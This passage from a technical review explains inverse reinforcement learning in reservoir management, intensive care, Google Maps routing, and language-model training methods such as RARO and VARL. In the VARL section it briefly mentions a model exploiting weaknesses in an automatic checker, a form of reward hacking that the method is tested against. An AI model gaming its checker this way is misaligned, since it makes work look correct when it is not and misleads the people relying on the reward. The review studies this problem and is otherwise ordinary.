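Step 3 works because an optimal operator cannot gain from a small change. If releasing slightly more water when the lake is high would improve the flood score by 2 and worsen the supply score by 3, the two effects cancel only if flooding has a weight of 0.6 and supply has a weight of 0.4. This condition is necessary but not sufficient for optimality, since small changes also make no difference at the worst setting of a rule.

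To find out when the aims changed, the researchers fitted weights to each of the roughly 2,000 runs of consecutive years and chose the division into periods that best explained the whole record. If each fit took 300 hours, as it did for the warehouse robot, this would take almost 70 years of computing, so the method depends on avoiding the inner loop.

| Period | Flood control | Water supply | Drought prevention |
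|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record, one set of weights | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1960–1988 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 1989–2002 | 0.94 | 0.06 for these two together | |
| 2003–2010 | about 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

In two earlier periods, 1946–1949 and 1950–1959, the weights favoured flood control. The later changes match a flood in 1987, when the lake reached its highest recorded level, and extreme droughts in 2003, 2005 and 2006. A single fit to the whole record hides these changes, and its weights don't describe any period since 1960 well.

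The researchers also compared the operator's record with the best achievable trade-offs between flooding and supply, which an earlier study had computed. The operator came close to them, and did well on floods but had large water shortages. This agrees with the weights for the whole record, but it doesn't test the changes between periods.

The number of periods is less certain. The fit improved a lot when the researchers allowed two periods instead of one, and by smaller amounts after that. They considered four or five periods suitable and preferred five because it was the easiest to interpret. The match with historical events is weaker evidence than it seems, since they chose the division partly because it made historical sense. They also could not explain why the flood-control period starts in 1989 rather than right after the flood.

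The weakest assumption is that three features describe what the operator wanted. The researchers warn that a badly designed reward tends to put all the weight on one feature, and the weight of 0.94 for 1989–2002 comes close to that. They say the flood penalty applies to small releases when the lake is high and the drought penalty applies to large releases when it is low, but the published formulas for both depend only on the size of the release. If the researchers used those formulas, a high flood weight shows only that the operator favoured large releases.

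They ran a harder test on highway driving, where they had a traffic simulator. Ten people supplied 5.5 hours of driving. They sorted the drivers into four groups with different rewards and trained a new policy on each group's reward. The new policy generally scored higher on that reward than the human drivers did, but in one group it scored worst of all because the training had failed. They didn't report a similar test of the dam operator's weights.

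### Intensive care: when the record leaves things out

Intensive care units record treatments and vital signs hour by hour, so they supply many long expert demonstrations. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier uses of IRL for sepsis, low blood pressure, and ventilation and sedation. Chao Yu, Jiming Liu and Hongyi Zhao published the work on ventilation and sedation in 2019.

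In most of the experiments described so far, the algorithm could run a policy to see what happened. In a hospital, this would mean giving patients whatever treatment an early and probably wrong reward favoured. The same danger rules out the retraining test. The analyst has only the existing records, and Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that an algorithm limited to such data cannot explore actions that are absent from it.

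A simulator built from the records is only a partial solution. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, and the records don't fully show how sick they were, deaths will be more common among patients who got the drug, even if it helps. A policy trained in that simulator would learn to withhold the drug.

The analyst could instead judge the new policy from patients whose doctors happened to do what it recommends. Benac and colleagues used 1,684 stays by patients with low blood pressure at a Boston hospital, with about 59 hourly decisions per stay. If a policy agrees with the doctors on 90 per cent of decisions, and the disagreements are independent, it will agree with every decision in only 0.2 per cent of stays of that length, or about three of the 1,684.

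Benac and colleagues study what happens when doctors use information that the records omit. In their example, treatment A is best for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but blood pressure is missing from the data. Under ordinary IRL, B therefore appears to be the better treatment, and the doctors seem to make a mistake a quarter of the time. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model would fit the data perfectly if B were worth 1.10 more than A for every patient.

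Their method estimates how much information might be missing:

1. Fit one reward to all the patients, using only the recorded measurements.
2. Freeze that reward and give each stay its own adjustment, which can make particular treatments more or less attractive in particular regions of the state space.
3. Penalise large adjustments, so that each stay gets only as much as its doctor's actions require.
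4. Take the average size of the adjustments as a measure of the missing information.

The measure was tested in simulations where the hidden facts were known. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact determined the right action and 2.7 when two independent facts did. In the hospital data, some of the measurements were hidden from the algorithm to check whether the adjustments grew. The possible actions were no treatment, a drug to raise blood pressure, intravenous fluid, or both.

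| Information given to the algorithm | Actions matched by the shared reward | Actions matched with adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| All 14 measurements and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

The adjustments shrank when the algorithm received useful measurements and hardly changed when it received uninformative ones, as they should. But the high match rates are weak evidence about the reward. Each adjustment has 120 numbers, one for each of 4 actions in 30 regions, to fit about 59 decisions. The penalty pushes many of those numbers close to zero, but the method still tests each adjustment on the same actions it was fitted to. For a new patient, the analyst would have only the shared reward, which matched 63 per cent of actions.

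The method also assumes that the doctors were nearly optimal. If two doctors treat identical patients differently out of habit, or if one of them makes a mistake, the adjustments will grow just as they would if a measurement were missing. Benac and colleagues accept that choosing between these explanations depends on whether the analyst trusts the doctors or the records more. A large adjustment is therefore a reason to ask the doctors what they saw before assuming that the reward describes their aims.

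### Route planning: 110 million demonstrations

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a case with abundant data. Google's researchers trained on 110 million recorded routes and validated on 10 million, in a road network with 200 million states. An average car trip covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 road segments. The researchers didn't discount future rewards, so every segment up to the destination counted equally.

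The largest reward model had 360 million parameters. It combined a small neural network, which used features such as travel time and road type, with a separate parameter for each link in the road network. With about 100 links per route, the training data contain roughly 30 observations per parameter on average, though quiet streets have far fewer. A penalty kept each link's parameter at zero unless changing it improved the fit to the recorded routes enough to outweigh the penalty.

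Worldwide, the learned reward reproduced 49.6 per cent of drivers' routes exactly, compared with 42.8 per cent for a planner that minimised travel time plus hand-tuned penalties, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which the researchers had no worldwide data, the gain was 24.1 per cent. Even with this much data, the reward did not exactly reproduce about half of the car routes, but many of the misses were close. The predicted and actual routes overlapped by 72 per cent on average.

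Before training the worldwide model, the researchers compared reward models in nine metropolitan areas, using the same algorithm for all of them:

| Reward for driving | Parameters in the worldwide version | Routes matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| One parameter per link | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network and one parameter per link | 360 million | 50.3% |

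Adding parameters clearly helped here, but a small set of features can be safer when there are only a few hundred demonstrations. The model of driver behaviour also mattered. With the largest reward function, an algorithm that assumes drivers always take the best route matched 46.8 per cent of routes, while the models that allow for noise in drivers' choices all matched about 50 per cent.

The noisy models performed almost equally well. For cars, the new algorithm beat maximum entropy IRL by 0.23 percentage points, which fell just short of significance at the 5 per cent level even with 360,000 validation routes. A few dozen held-out demonstrations would be far too few to detect a difference this small.

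#### Shortening the planning

Planning took most of the effort. At each point on a recorded route, the new algorithm considers every possible path over the next H steps. It then assumes that the driver takes the best route from there to the destination, which a standard shortest-path search finds with little computation. With no limit on H, this is maximum entropy IRL, and with H = 1 it is the Boltzmann model. The researchers got the best accuracy with H = 10, which also trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy IRL. They suggest that people may weigh many nearby options and think only roughly about the rest of the trip.

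This differs from learning with a smaller discount factor, because rewards still count in full all the way to the destination. Only the model of the driver's choices becomes simpler after H steps.

The simplification also avoids a problem with maximum entropy IRL when there is no discounting. Suppose a driver has three ways to continue from every junction, and each step has a reward of −c. Each extra step triples the number of routes but multiplies the probability of each route by exp(−c). If c is below about 1.1, the number of routes grows faster than their probability falls, and the model predicts that the driver will wander forever. The researchers saw training become unstable when rewards came close to zero, and they prove that the new algorithm doesn't have this problem for any finite H.

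They also made training 2.7 times faster by merging road segments that offer no choice and splitting the busiest junctions. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. The final model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years of computing on a single graphics processor, spread across a large cluster.

#### What the road rewards mean

A learned reward suits route planning better than a cloned policy because the destination changes with every trip, and a policy would need a different rule for each destination. With a learned reward, the researchers can compute the reward for each link once, store it, and use a fast search for any destination.

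However, stored rewards can compensate for map errors instead of reflecting preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so the algorithm gave it a large positive reward to cancel the map's penalty. This improves the recommended routes, but anyone who corrected the map and kept the learned reward would send too many drivers down that road.

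The most doubtful assumption is that the routes show what people would freely choose. The recordings came from people who had navigation turned on, so many of them were presumably following the app's suggestions, and the reward may partly reproduce how the old planner ranked routes. The researchers acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect people's true preferences, despite their efforts to remove poor routes. Rewards learned in one region also predicted routes less well in others, so even 110 million demonstrations don't guarantee that a reward will work well in a new region.

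### Language models: known dynamics, unknown reward

For a language model, the dynamics are known exactly, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate transition probabilities. Sun and van der Schaar describe writing as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added to the end. The model can generate millions of answers without endangering anyone, and it can restart from the middle of an expert's answer.

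Knowing the dynamics doesn't supply the reward. The dynamics cover only the text itself, so they can't be used to predict whether a reader will find the answer useful. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that language environments are shaped like trees, so each text can arise in only one way. The same state therefore rarely appears twice in the demonstrations. Unlike the record of a cyclist who faced the same choice every morning, a data set with one expert answer per question doesn't show how often the expert would have written something else.

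The reward also remains ambiguous. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) treats a whole answer as one action and uses the usual fine-tuning penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under that penalty, only differences between the rewards of answers to the same question affect the best policy, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one question leaves the best policy the same. The demonstrations can therefore show which of two answers to the same question is better, but not how answers to different questions compare.

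The analyst must still choose a discount factor. With γ = 1, a correct answer is worth the same whatever its length. With γ = 0.999, a reward at the end is worth 0.74 of its full value after 300 tokens but only 0.05 after 3,000, which strongly favours short answers. That may suit a factual question but not a hard mathematical problem that requires long reasoning.

#### RARO: learning to reason from finished answers

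Expert answers seldom include the reasoning that led to them. To train a reasoning model by maximising the probability of an expert's answer, one would have to add up the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many. Cai and colleagues avoid this with RARO, which learns a reward for the final answer and leaves the model free to find its own reasoning:

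1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. The same model, now acting as a critic, sees this answer next to the expert's and says which one the expert wrote, or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns a reward for identifying the expert, and the writer earns one for fooling the critic. Both get a partial reward for a tie.
4. Reinforcement learning updates both roles, and the process repeats.

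Cai and colleagues first tried a critic that scored one answer at a time. As the writer approached the expert's level, the critic gave equally good answers 0 or 1 at random, which made training unstable. Comparing answers in pairs and allowing ties reduced this noise. They also train the critic on answers from earlier in training so that it can still detect old mistakes.

RARO was tested on small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows its improvement over the best alternative that also learned without an automatic checker. These alternatives included supervised fine-tuning.

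| Task | Model size | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown: combine four numbers to make 24 | 1.5 billion | 13.7% in accuracy |
| DeepMath: general mathematics problems | 7 billion | 8.2% in accuracy |
| Writing poetry | 7 billion | 19.1% in win rate against expert poems |

The two mathematical tasks are an unusually clear test of RARO, because the researchers could mark its answers without using the marks to train it. On Countdown, RARO did almost as well as reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. Another language model, GPT-5, judged the poetry, so that score depends on how GPT-5 rates poems.

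All three tests measure how well the policy writes, not whether the critic has learned what the experts value. The method relies on the questionable assumption that whatever distinguishes the experts' answers also makes them good. If experts tend to use a particular layout, the critic can reward the layout, and the policy will learn it along with the mathematics. The critic also only compares answers, so analysts have no individual scores to inspect.

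#### VARL: adding human style to a checker

For some tasks, a checker can test only part of what people want. A test suite can show that a program works, but not that a programmer would be happy to maintain it. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) presents VARL, which multiplies two scores to get the reward. The checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a discriminator scores how closely the answer resembles human demonstrations.

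Suppose two corrections to a program both pass the tests, and the discriminator scores them 0.9 and 0.2. Those scores are also their final rewards, so the model learns to prefer the more human-like correction. A third correction that looks perfectly human but fails the tests gets 0. If VARL added the test result and the discriminator's score instead of multiplying them, the third correction would get almost 1 and the working but unusual one only 1.2, so training would push the model much less strongly towards programs that work.

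The researchers tested VARL on fixing bugs, keeping a model's answers varied, and preventing it from exploiting weaknesses in the checker. In the bug-fixing test, training on the checker alone gave the highest accuracy, but the model rewrote much more code than people do. Supervised fine-tuning and the discriminator alone kept the edits small but fixed fewer bugs. VARL had strong accuracy, and its edits were about as large as the human ones. Matching human style therefore meant losing some accuracy, and the demonstrations don't show whether the people who wrote them would accept that loss.

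Demonstrations are not always scarce for language models. Cai and colleagues point to highly rated answers on question-and-answer websites, while Zeng and colleagues say that expert answers usually cost more to collect than comparisons between answers. Both can be true, since a company may find plenty of existing answers to programming questions but have to pay specialists to write answers about its own products.

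### The four domains compared

For language models, the table uses the amounts of data with which Wiliński and colleagues tested PARED, their reward with eight features.

| Domain | Demonstrations | Horizon | Objectives | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 65 years of daily records from one dam | 365 daily decisions per demonstration | Flood control, water supply and drought prevention, with unknown weights | Estimated weights stay the same for 4 to 29 years, then shift |
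| Intensive care | 1,684 stays, about 100,000 hourly steps | About 59 hourly decisions per stay | Not listed separately; one learned reward for treating low blood pressure | Patients change hourly; the method assumes one shared reward for all stays |
| Route planning | 110 million routes for training | About 100 road segments per car trip, with no discounting | Time, distance, road type and other features, combined in one reward | Roads can open or close at any time; the data cover two weeks |
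| Language models | 500 or 4,000 written answers | One decision if the whole answer is the action, or hundreds to thousands of tokens | Correctness, helpfulness, safety and style, depending on the task | The policy changes throughout training, so the critic or discriminator must keep learning |
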